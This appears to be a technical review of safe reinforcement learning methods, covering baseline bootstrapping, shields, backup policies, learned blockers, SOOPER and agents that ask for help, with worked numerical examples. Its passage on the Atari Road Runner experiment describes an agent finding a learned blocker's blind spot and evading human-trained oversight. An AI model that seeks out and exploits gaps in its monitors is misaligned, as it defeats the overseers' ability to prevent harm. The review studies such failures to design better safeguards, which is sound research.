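Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with random datasets and looked at the worst 1% of runs as well as the average. On average, ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline, but it quite often produced a disastrous policy. Even large datasets contained some actions that the baseline had taken only once or twice, and the learner relied on lucky outcomes from those actions. In randomly generated environments with a very good baseline, only SPIBB and its variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline and little data, both were too cautious.

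They also adapted SPIBB to neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of how similar each situation was to those in the data. Ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the average result at thresholds of 1 and above, and the average of the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

The same idea can apply to a whole policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if a cautious estimate of its improvement is above zero, and otherwise keeps the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, this method chose a worse policy at most 5% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide whether a language model should generate several answers and keep the best, or give its first answer.

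### Statistical and protective closeness

SPIBB's guarantee is about expected return, not safety in the everyday sense. Suppose a baseline driver earns 100 points per drive and never crashes. A new policy earns 102 points per drive, but once in 1,000 drives it crashes and loses 1,000 points. Its expected return is 101, so it counts as a safe improvement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and sets no limit on how dangerous the new policy may be.

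Most offline reinforcement learning stays close to the data for statistical reasons. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) explain that a learner tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from its data, and that a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy keeps the learner away from those actions. Their experiments used data from partially trained policies with added noise. Staying near such a policy makes the value estimates more reliable, even though the policy itself is not trustworthy.

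Staying near the learned policy can also reduce the amount of data needed. Hao and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, the number of recorded runs needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with the usual 1/ε² without a penalty. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. But "best" here means best after subtracting the penalty, and the proof doesn't cover accident avoidance.

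Safe-Support Q-Learning uses the same penalty to keep the agent safe. The mathematics is identical, so any extra safety must come from the assumption that the behaviour policy stays in the safe set.

The two purposes can also call for opposite choices. If staying close only compensates for scarce data, it should matter less as data accumulate. Fox and colleagues reduce their penalty over time, and SPIBB copies the baseline in fewer places as the counts rise. If staying close is for protection, more recordings of safe driving don't justify relaxing the limit, because they contain no information about what happens outside the safe set. The two purposes conflict most clearly in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process weakens the penalty there, which encourages exploration. That helped a simulated hand open a door, but a protective limit should be strictest in those states.

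It also matters which policy the agent stays close to. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove that performance improves steadily if each update stays within a certain distance of the current policy. But the current policy changes with every update, so many small steps may take the agent far from where it started. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a fixed limit instead. It first finds a range of network parameter values for which the policy's preferred action is certified safe in each of a chosen set of states. If an update takes the parameters outside that range, the algorithm moves them back. The certificate doesn't cover states outside the chosen set.

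### Adding a shield to SPIBB

Galesloot and colleagues combine the two purposes by adding a shield to SPIBB. The shield is a rule that removes actions whose risk is too high. Their method requires knowledge of which states are unsafe, which are the agent's targets and which transitions are possible. It then estimates the probability of each transition from the recordings, with a margin of error. At 99.9% confidence, the margin is about 0.2 for an action with 100 observations and about 0.02 for one with 10,000.

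For each action, the algorithm calculates the highest risk of failure consistent with these margins, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield removes the action if this risk exceeds a limit θ. It also removes these actions from the baseline, so SPIBB cannot fall back on them. With a chosen level of confidence (90% in the experiments), all remaining actions stay within the limit in the real environment.

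The limit applies to each state separately and ignores the risks already taken. With θ slightly above 1%, an agent could take a 1% risk on each of 100 steps and stay within the limit every time, although its total risk would be about 63%. The paper uses a per-state limit anyway because it keeps the calculation manageable.

In tests on four simulated tasks, the shield helped most when data were scarce. The largest task was a maze with two moving ghosts. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and for every dataset size, the worst ten runs with the shield were better on average than all the runs without it. On a larger version of FrozenLake with few recordings, the shielded agent avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

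## How can an agent explore and fall back on a safe policy?

SPIBB learns from fixed recordings, so its agent never tries anything new while it learns. An agent that explores can find strategies the recordings don't contain, but it needs protection from its own experiments. A backup policy that engineers assume is safe can provide this protection by taking control when the exploring policy might break a safety limit. SafeDAgger similarly hands over control when it predicts a large deviation from the reference policy. But an exploring agent has to deviate to improve, so later methods predict harm instead.

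### Returning to familiar states

PI-SRL, an early method from García and Fernández's *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), uses unfamiliarity as its warning sign. It is designed for tasks where a safe but mediocre controller already exists and can serve as the backup policy. The agent stores states, each with an action. A new state is known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one, and unknown otherwise. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states when the backup policy acts.

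In the first phase of PI-SRL, the agent learns to copy the backup policy. In known states it repeats the stored action, and in unknown states the backup policy acts and the agent adds the state and action to its memory. As in DAgger, the agent's own behaviour therefore determines which states get labels. On a simulated helicopter, a clone built from 600,000 recorded steps of the backup policy crashed continually, while PI-SRL's clone hovered safely with a memory limited to 49,735 cases.

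In the second phase, the agent explores by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored actions. If the noise leads the agent into an unknown state, the backup policy acts until the agent returns to a known one. The algorithm learns only from runs whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far.

The choice of σ trades safety against improvement. In one task, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle into a garage, with steering commands between −1 and 1. The backup policy took the longer way around and earned 4.75 points per attempt. With σ = 0.0009, the car hit nothing in 500 attempts but improved only slightly. With σ = 0.09, it found the shorter route and averaged about 6.1 points, but it crashed about 79 times. With σ = 0.9, it crashed more often and earned less.

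García and Fernández acknowledge that only the first phase is completely safe. They suggest starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high, so they rely partly on accidents to set the safety parameter. Even the first phase is safe only under the conditions in which the agent learned. When they tripled the random noise in the car's steering, the clone kept hitting the wall without any exploration.

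PI-SRL assumes that every dangerous state is unknown. Like EnsembleDAgger, it therefore gives no warning in a familiar state next to a wall.

### A learned blocker

A person can often see that an accident is about to happen. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to protect agents that were learning Atari games. Nothing in a video game is irreparable, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action that would cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty each time this happened.

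They then trained a classifier, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it to oversee the agent from then on. Unlike SafeDAgger's safety policy, the blocker receives the proposed action as well as the image. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missed catastrophes, which meant more false alarms.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even worked on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

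The method failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. A learning agent can earn more points by dying at a certain moment and repeating part of that level than by moving on to the second. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer. The blocker had probably seen nothing similar in training, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

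The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The average death rate was 0.005 per frame without oversight, 0.002 with the original blocker and 0.0001 with the retrained one, which is still 100 deaths per million frames. If the reward favours an outcome that the blocker should prevent, the agent ends up searching for the blocker's mistakes as it explores.

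Penalties alone did not make the agents safe either. Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3, because further training overwrote what it had learned. The agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game while it was learning and 0.003 with learning switched off. The attempts stopped only when it also always chose its top-rated action. The blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

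The method also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. A more careful agent slows labelling, because the person has to watch longer to see each attempted catastrophe. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, it made only one attempt in about 100,000 observations. At that rate, the same training set would take about 110 days.

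All the catastrophes in the experiment were also ones that a player can avert at the last moment, unlike a skid on ice.

### Predicting violations

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replaced the person's judgement with a learned forecast. A neural network called the safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a safety constraint, for example by hitting a wall, after taking action a in state s. It learns from the relation

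Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (expected Q_risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if the state is itself a violation, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The factor γ_risk determines how much distant violations count towards the risk. With γ_risk = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in ten steps gives a risk of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and one in twenty steps gives 0.12. With a limit of 0.3, the agent would hand over to the safe policy in the first case but not the second.

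When the risk of a proposed action exceeds the limit, a recovery policy takes over and chooses actions with a low estimated risk. Like the critic that estimates risk, the recovery policy is learned, first from recordings that include violations and then from the agent's own experience, so it is not a trusted controller. Engineers can stage the recorded violations under supervision or take them from the robot's earlier tasks.

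Handovers complicate learning because the action taken differs from the one the exploring policy proposed. Suppose the exploring policy proposes steering left into a wall and the recovery policy brakes instead. Recovery RL stores the result under "left", so the exploring policy learns that steering left at this point makes the car stop, as if the handover were part of the environment. If the algorithm stored the result under "brake", the exploring policy would learn nothing about the consequences of proposing "left" and might keep proposing it.

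In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best of five earlier methods. It was 3 times more efficient on a physical robot that had to avoid an obstacle using camera images. Violations still occurred, and the method keeps the agent safe only if the critic's estimates are correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Neither is assured early in training.

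### Comparing an action with the backup policy's

Recovery RL compares each action's risk with a fixed limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) instead compares that risk with the risk of following the backup policy. Its algorithm, SAILR, hands control to the backup policy when the proposed action is riskier by more than a set amount.

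The two rules can disagree in both directions. The table uses invented risks and assumes that both rules use the same estimates. The fixed limit is 0.10, and the largest allowed difference is 0.02.

| Scene | Risk with backup policy | Risk after proposed action | Fixed limit | Comparison with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.001 | 0.05 | Explore | Hand over |
| Icy bend | 0.30 | 0.31 | Hand over | Explore |

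On the icy bend, handing over gains almost nothing because the backup policy is nearly as likely to crash. The comparison rule rejects a 5% risk on the open road, where the backup policy would avoid it. The differences in risk that the rule accepts also add up over a run, so 0.02 per step could mean certain failure within 50 steps.

SAILR trains the exploring policy on a modified task in which a handover ends the run. This task has no separate safety constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. The safety guarantee holds both during and after training if the handover rule meets certain conditions and the learned policy is nearly optimal for the modified task.

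### SOOPER's handover rule

SAILR's performance guarantee depends on handovers becoming rare. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantee comes with no formal conditions under which this happens. They prove that with their own algorithm, SOOPER, the need for handovers shrinks as the agent learns how its environment behaves.

At each step, the agent receives a reward and a cost, such as the force of a collision. Later costs count for less, by a factor γ per step, and the expected total for a run must stay within a budget d. The backup policy, which the paper calls a policy prior, is deliberately cautious. Engineers train it in a simulator or from recordings.

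SOOPER also learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. In practice this is an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement measures the model's uncertainty. With this model, the algorithm forecasts the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the backup policy:

Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵏ × (cost + λ × uncertainty), over all later steps k = 0, 1, 2, …

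The uncertainty term makes the forecast pessimistic where the world model has little data, and λ sets how pessimistic. At step t, the exploring policy may act only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.9, and the car incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first two steps.

| Step t | Cost so far | Forecast Q | γᵗ × Q | Total | Decision |
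|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Explore |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.15 | 4.15 | Explore |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.24 | 5.14 | Hand over |

The handover at step 2 still comes in time, because the total above 5 applies to the action the agent has just rejected. The forecast at step 1 already included the cost of the backup policy taking over at step 2, so the expected total after the handover is at most 4.15. The rule effectively reserves enough of the budget at every step for the backup policy to finish the run.

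Suppose the uncertainty penalty contributed 1.5 to the forecast of 4.0 at step 2. If more data reduce the penalty to 0.5, the forecast falls to 3.0 and the total to 1.9 + 2.43 = 4.33. The agent may then take the action it previously had to reject.

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues allows the same risk again in every state. SOOPER avoids this by keeping a running total, so costs the agent has already incurred leave less room for later experiments. The backup policy doesn't have to be good everywhere. If it would do badly in an unfamiliar place, an accurate forecast of its cost there is high, and the agent stays away.

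The safety proof requires the backup policy to keep control until the run ends. The printed rule omits this requirement and tests each step afresh, so anyone implementing the rule has to add the requirement.

### Training inside the learned model

SOOPER repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment under the handover rule and records what happens.
2. The algorithm retrains the world model on all the data so far.
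3. It recalculates the cost forecast for the backup policy.
4. It trains the exploring policy inside the world model, where crashes do no harm.

In step 4, a simulated run ends as soon as the handover rule would call the backup policy. The exploring policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from there. Suppose that estimate is 20 points. If another route avoids a handover and earns 30, the exploring policy learns to take it. If the other route earns only 15, the exploring policy does better to let the backup policy take over. In SAILR, by contrast, engineers must set the handover reward manually.

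When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings from the simulated runs, the agent got no signal that it was triggering handovers, and its costs stayed higher in the two tasks they examined. The number of handovers fell during training when the endings were kept.

The agent also earns a bonus in simulation for visiting states where the world model is uncertain. Without this bonus, it might never collect the data needed to learn that a better route is safe, especially if the route looks unrewarding at first. SOOPER explores and pursues the task at the same time, whereas earlier methods often explored without regard to reward and pursued the task only later.

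### The safety theorem

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training run. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The environment's dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, within known limits.
- The true dynamics lie inside the world model's error bars for every state and action.
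- The backup policy keeps within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

The proof works step by step, like the table above. The backup policy is safe at the start by assumption, and each accepted action leaves enough of the budget for the backup policy to finish.

The third assumption is the hardest to check. If none of the neural networks has data on ice, they may all predict normal grip. The forecast would be too low, and the agent would keep exploring.

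The theorem also requires a very large λ. The formula is

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) × β/σ

where C is at least the largest cost of a single step, m is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the error bars and σ is the size of the random disturbances. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 on one step would add about 6 to the forecast, more than the whole budget in the example. The experiments treat λ as an adjustable setting. In a test with a pole on a cart, larger values kept the agent within the limit more reliably, while smaller ones earned more reward.

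Like SPIBB's guarantee, a limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, a budget of 0.01 allows, on average, one early crash per 100 runs. Later crashes count for less because costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 adds about 0.13. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

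### The regret bound

The second theorem concerns performance. Regret here is the gap between the reward of the best policy that meets the budget and the reward the agent actually earns, added up over N training runs. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment from that many runs. If Γ were constant, the average regret per run would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 times as many runs would cut it by a factor of ten. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during training.

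But Γ also grows with N. If it grew like the natural logarithm of N, the bound on the average regret would rise for about the first 1,100 runs before falling. The theorem therefore gives little practical information about how fast a robot that can make only a few hundred runs will learn.

The proof divides the regret into the ordinary loss from planning with an imperfect model and the loss from unnecessary handovers, which occur when a pessimistic forecast makes a safe action look unsafe. Both losses shrink as the model's uncertainty shrinks.

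The second part requires the best policy to leave some of the budget unused. The bound on unnecessary handovers is proportional to the uncertainty divided by this unused margin, so halving the margin doubles the bound. The backup policy must also incur no more cost than the best policy, whatever state they start from. If it incurs more, SOOPER may find only the best policy it can reach with that backup. This is a special case of the problem that an agent cannot safely reach some safe regions.

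### Tests of SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. They trained the backup policies under altered physics, for example with a different pole length or a car model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, and then had the agents learn under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard algorithms that don't guarantee safety during learning. All the methods started from the same policies.

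SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it improved on the backup policy at least as much as any other method that met the limit. Each recorded cost was an average, normally over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

In another test, the backup policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a simulated robot that had to reach goals among obstacles. SOOPER outperformed the other methods and again stayed within the limit. It also learned to swing up the pole from three successive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, and its performance was nearly optimal.

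The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the system that tracked its position. With a backup policy from a simulator, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit across five repetitions and ended with about twice the backup policy's reward. In five more repetitions, with a backup policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, SOOPER also improved the reward within the limit.

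In the simulated version of this task, the cost depended on the car's kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, with an added penalty for leaving the arena. A gentle bump therefore adds much less to the cost than a fast collision, and the car can touch a tyre and still stay within the limit.

In further simulations, Wendl and colleagues tested how much the backup policy matters by halving the size of the goal in one task, which made it harder to find. Agents that learned from scratch failed within 200 runs. An agent that started from a trained policy but used simple braking as its backup stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A good backup policy can therefore guide the search as well as protect the agent. SOOPER also kept within the limits with random disturbances of up to 0.25 added to actions between −1 and 1. This noise breaks the theorem's first assumption, so the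 method can tolerate at least some departures from the theory.

### Checking several possible worlds

An agent can also check a whole policy before each run instead of planning to hand over partway through. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SBSRL, which samples several possible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every one. If the reduced budget is 5 and a policy has an expected cost of 3 in four sampled models and 6 in the fifth, SBSRL rejects it even though the average is only 3.6.

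Vignola and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties like SOOPER's can make an agent too cautious, and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. SBSRL replaces the bonus with a minimum on the total uncertainty of the states visited in each run. This minimum has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn, so exploration stops.

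The theorems guarantee that, with high probability, every training run meets the budget in expectation and exploration ends after a finite number of runs. The final policy is then nearly as good as any the agent could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies, as long as those policies leave a small safety margin.

The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth everywhere. That number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four state variables and moderate values for the other quantities in the formula, it is about 1.5 billion. The budget must also shrink to allow for the remaining error, by an amount that grows with the square of the run's length. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the safety guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

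In two simulated tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. On a real race car, SBSRL started from a policy trained on recordings, and it raised the reward while staying within the limit in three repetitions. The version that relied on an average cost estimate had higher costs. This supports checking the models separately, although three repetitions of one task are a small sample.

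SOOPER and SBSRL both train the agent in separate runs and assume that someone returns it to a starting position after each one. Neither method's theorem covers an agent that must learn in one continuous run without resets.

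## Can an agent that asks for help be proved to avoid catastrophe?

Without resets, some mistakes are permanent, and an agent can't identify them all by careful planning alone. Suppose it has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a place where it earns 1 point on every later step, the other to a place where it earns nothing, and it can never leave either. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). The agent has no evidence favouring either action, so it can only guess. Over 1,000 steps, it earns 999 fewer points if it guesses wrong than if it guesses right, so it loses about 500 points on average by guessing.

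Any proof that an agent learns well has to exclude this problem. Most proofs assume that the agent can recover from every error, for example because someone resets it. Some make this assumption implicitly, by evaluating the agent only from its current state. An agent stuck in Hell then counts as perfect, because every action there is equally bad. Other proofs assume the agent has prior knowledge, such as SOOPER's backup policy, which is safe from the start.

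An agent can also ask for help. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a single query to the reference policy is enough to avoid catastrophe. But an agent that queries at every step never learns to act alone, so a useful proof must show that both catastrophes and queries become rare.

### Acting only where plausible models agree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for environments that never reset. It starts with a list of candidate policies, each a guess at how the reference policy behaves. Each candidate has a prior weight, which expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

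1. It ranks the candidates by their current weight.
2. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The number α is a small constant that engineers choose.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it queries the reference policy, which then chooses the action.
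5. After a query, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the chosen action, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a car approaches a yellow light and has three candidates.

| Candidate | Weight | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.01, the imitator keeps all three. Among them, the lowest probability is 0 for braking and 0.1 for accelerating, so the imitator queries with probability 0.9. If the reference policy brakes, C's weight falls to zero, A's rises to 0.81 and B's falls to 0.19. At the next such light, the imitator brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.3. With α = 0.1, it would have dropped C from the start, so a smaller α makes it more cautious.

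A weighted average of the candidates would work less well because, before the query, it would accelerate with probability 0.22, more than twice the reference policy's probability if A is correct. The lowest probability can never exceed the true one as long as the true policy is among the kept candidates, so an imitator that uses it is also a useful base for limits on KL divergence.

### The imitator's theorems

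The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true reference policy is on the list. Let w be its prior weight, |A| the number of actions and θ_t the probability of a query at step t. The first theorem limits queries:

expected value of Σ θ_t³ ≤ S, where S = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

The sum covers every step the imitator takes, so the query probability must shrink towards zero. The number of queries can still grow without limit. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and would never stop querying.

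The bound is also very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, S is 2 × 2,412 × 10⁹, or about 4.8 × 10¹². An imitator that queried at every one of the first 4.8 trillion steps would still satisfy the theorem. At 30 steps per second, as in Zhang and Cho's simulator, those steps would take about 5,000 years.

The second theorem concerns the true policy's place among the kept candidates:

probability that the true policy is never dropped ≥ 1 − α/w

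For the same numbers, this is 90%. Reducing α to 0.0001 raises it to 99% but makes S a thousand times larger.

Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest letting the reference policy make every decision at first, so that the true policy's weight grows before the imitator acts. If the weight rose to 0.5 and engineers set α to 0.05, S would fall from 4.8 trillion to 960,000, and the second theorem would still give 90%. This works when many candidates make wrong predictions early on, but in the worst case each query eliminates only one of them.

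The third theorem states that events that are unlikely under the reference policy stay unlikely. Let p be the probability of some event within t steps if the reference policy always acts. Write X = t²S and y = X/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator, and that the true policy has stayed among the kept candidates, is at most

X / (ln y − 3 ln ln(1 + y^(1/3)))³

This bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With the numbers above, it falls below 1 even for a single step only if p is less than about 10^(−7,300). In practice, the theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only for events that the reference policy would essentially never cause.

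This example shows how an unlikely event can become more likely. Suppose A is the true policy and the imitator has kept A and B. The imitator accelerates by itself with probability 0.1. It queries with probability 0.3, and the reference policy then accelerates with probability 0.1, which adds 0.03. The total probability of accelerating is 0.13 instead of 0.10. In general, while the true policy is among the kept candidates, an action's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1 + θ_t at each step. These factors multiply, so over 100 steps an event can become about 14,000 times as likely if θ_t is 0.1, but only 2.7 times as likely if it is 0.01. An event with probability zero stays at zero.

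The third theorem also requires the environment and the reference policy to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. On a road, for example, other drivers would have to treat the car the same whether a person or the imitator was driving.

### The travel agency test

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated task in which a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she specifies whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. She asks for each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly fit some other pattern better. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

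In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries per run, and no client ever left. Clients make requests on about three steps in eight, so the employee had to handle about one request in 25.

If all candidates start with equal weight, S for this task is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to give a useful limit on queries. The second theorem guarantees that the true policy stays among the kept candidates, except with a probability of about five in a billion. The tiny α therefore gave a strong safety guarantee with few queries, although the theory could not have predicted that so few would be needed.

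The task was easy in two respects. The list contained the true policy by design, and the requests arrived at random, so a bad recommendation could not lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations.

### Local generalization

Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs a weight for every candidate, which often takes too much computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weights with a measure of distance between states.

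In their model, each action in each state has a payoff μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the reference policy's answers to its queries. Regret is the reference policy's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

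The agent must also be able to apply an answer from one state in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If π\* is the reference policy and s and s′ are two states, then

|μ(s, π\*(s)) − μ(s, π\*(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Copying what the reference policy did in a similar state is almost as safe as asking again. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, copying adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

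### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, safety cannot be guaranteed in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the reference policy would certainly have avoided.

The proof represents each state as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is equally safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to a small peak in the middle. Because the risk changes gradually, local generalization holds. But the safe action can differ from one section to the next, so an agent that asks for help in one section learns nothing about the others.

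For example, take L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. The agent makes no queries in at least 9,000 sections, which contain about 900,000 steps, and it guesses wrong on half of those steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can't succeed here because the reference policy may follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume the reference policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules "brake if the gap is shorter than some distance" has VC dimension 1, because no choice of distance makes the car brake for a longer gap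 but not for a shorter one. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and so grows without limit.

If only the VC dimension is finite, the proof also requires that the states not be too concentrated in any small region. The proof doesn't need this condition if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, and it then holds even when an adversary chooses each state freely.

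### Querying when far from familiar states

Plaut and colleagues' agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a distance check:

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the answers it has received so far.
2. The agent looks through the states where an earlier distance check led to a query, and finds the nearest one in which the reference policy chose the same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent queries, copies the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
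4. The agent also queries at random on a small share of steps, to train the learning algorithm.

Step 2 considers only states where the reference policy took the action the algorithm proposes, so the agent may ask for help even in familiar surroundings. Suppose a car is in a state close to many where the reference policy braked, but the algorithm proposes to accelerate. The car asks for help if the nearest state where the reference policy accelerated is far away.

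Because of the random queries, and unlike in SafeDAgger, any state can receive a label, even one that looks familiar.

The 2025 paper analyses this combination in three parts, which the authors call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one.

- **Occasional answers.** Take a learning algorithm designed to be told the right action after every step, and tell it only on about k random steps out of T. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most T/k times its limit for k steps with full information. If that limit is 10 mistakes and the agent queries on a tenth of steps, it makes at most 100.
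- **Costly mistakes.** The distance check ensures that a mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. With L = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 100 mistakes add at most 0.1 in total.
- **Reward.** If an algorithm is guaranteed to add at most r to the total risk, its expected reward in one continuous run is at most (T + 1)r below the reference policy's. This assumes that each step earns between 0 and 1 and that similar states also permit similar actions as far as rewards are concerned.

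The last result holds because the algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee has to cover every possible choice of which outcomes count as catastrophes. One such choice counts failing to reach the places the reference policy would have reached. An algorithm that kept a car parked would avoid every crash, but it would fail under that choice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell had left the question of reward open. The first version of *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025) answered it. According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier work had proved that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient when errors are permanent and the number of states is infinite.

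### How many queries?

If n numbers describe each state, the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on added catastrophe risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table gives these quantities for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions n | Queries | Regret factor | Distance threshold ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
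| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With ten dimensions, the agent would ask for help on more than half of all steps, because the answers it gets have to cover the space of possible states. About 10,000 squares of width 0.01 cover a unit square, but covering a ten-dimensional unit cube that finely would take 10²⁰ cubes. The agent therefore has to treat much more distant states as familiar, and each mistake can do more harm.

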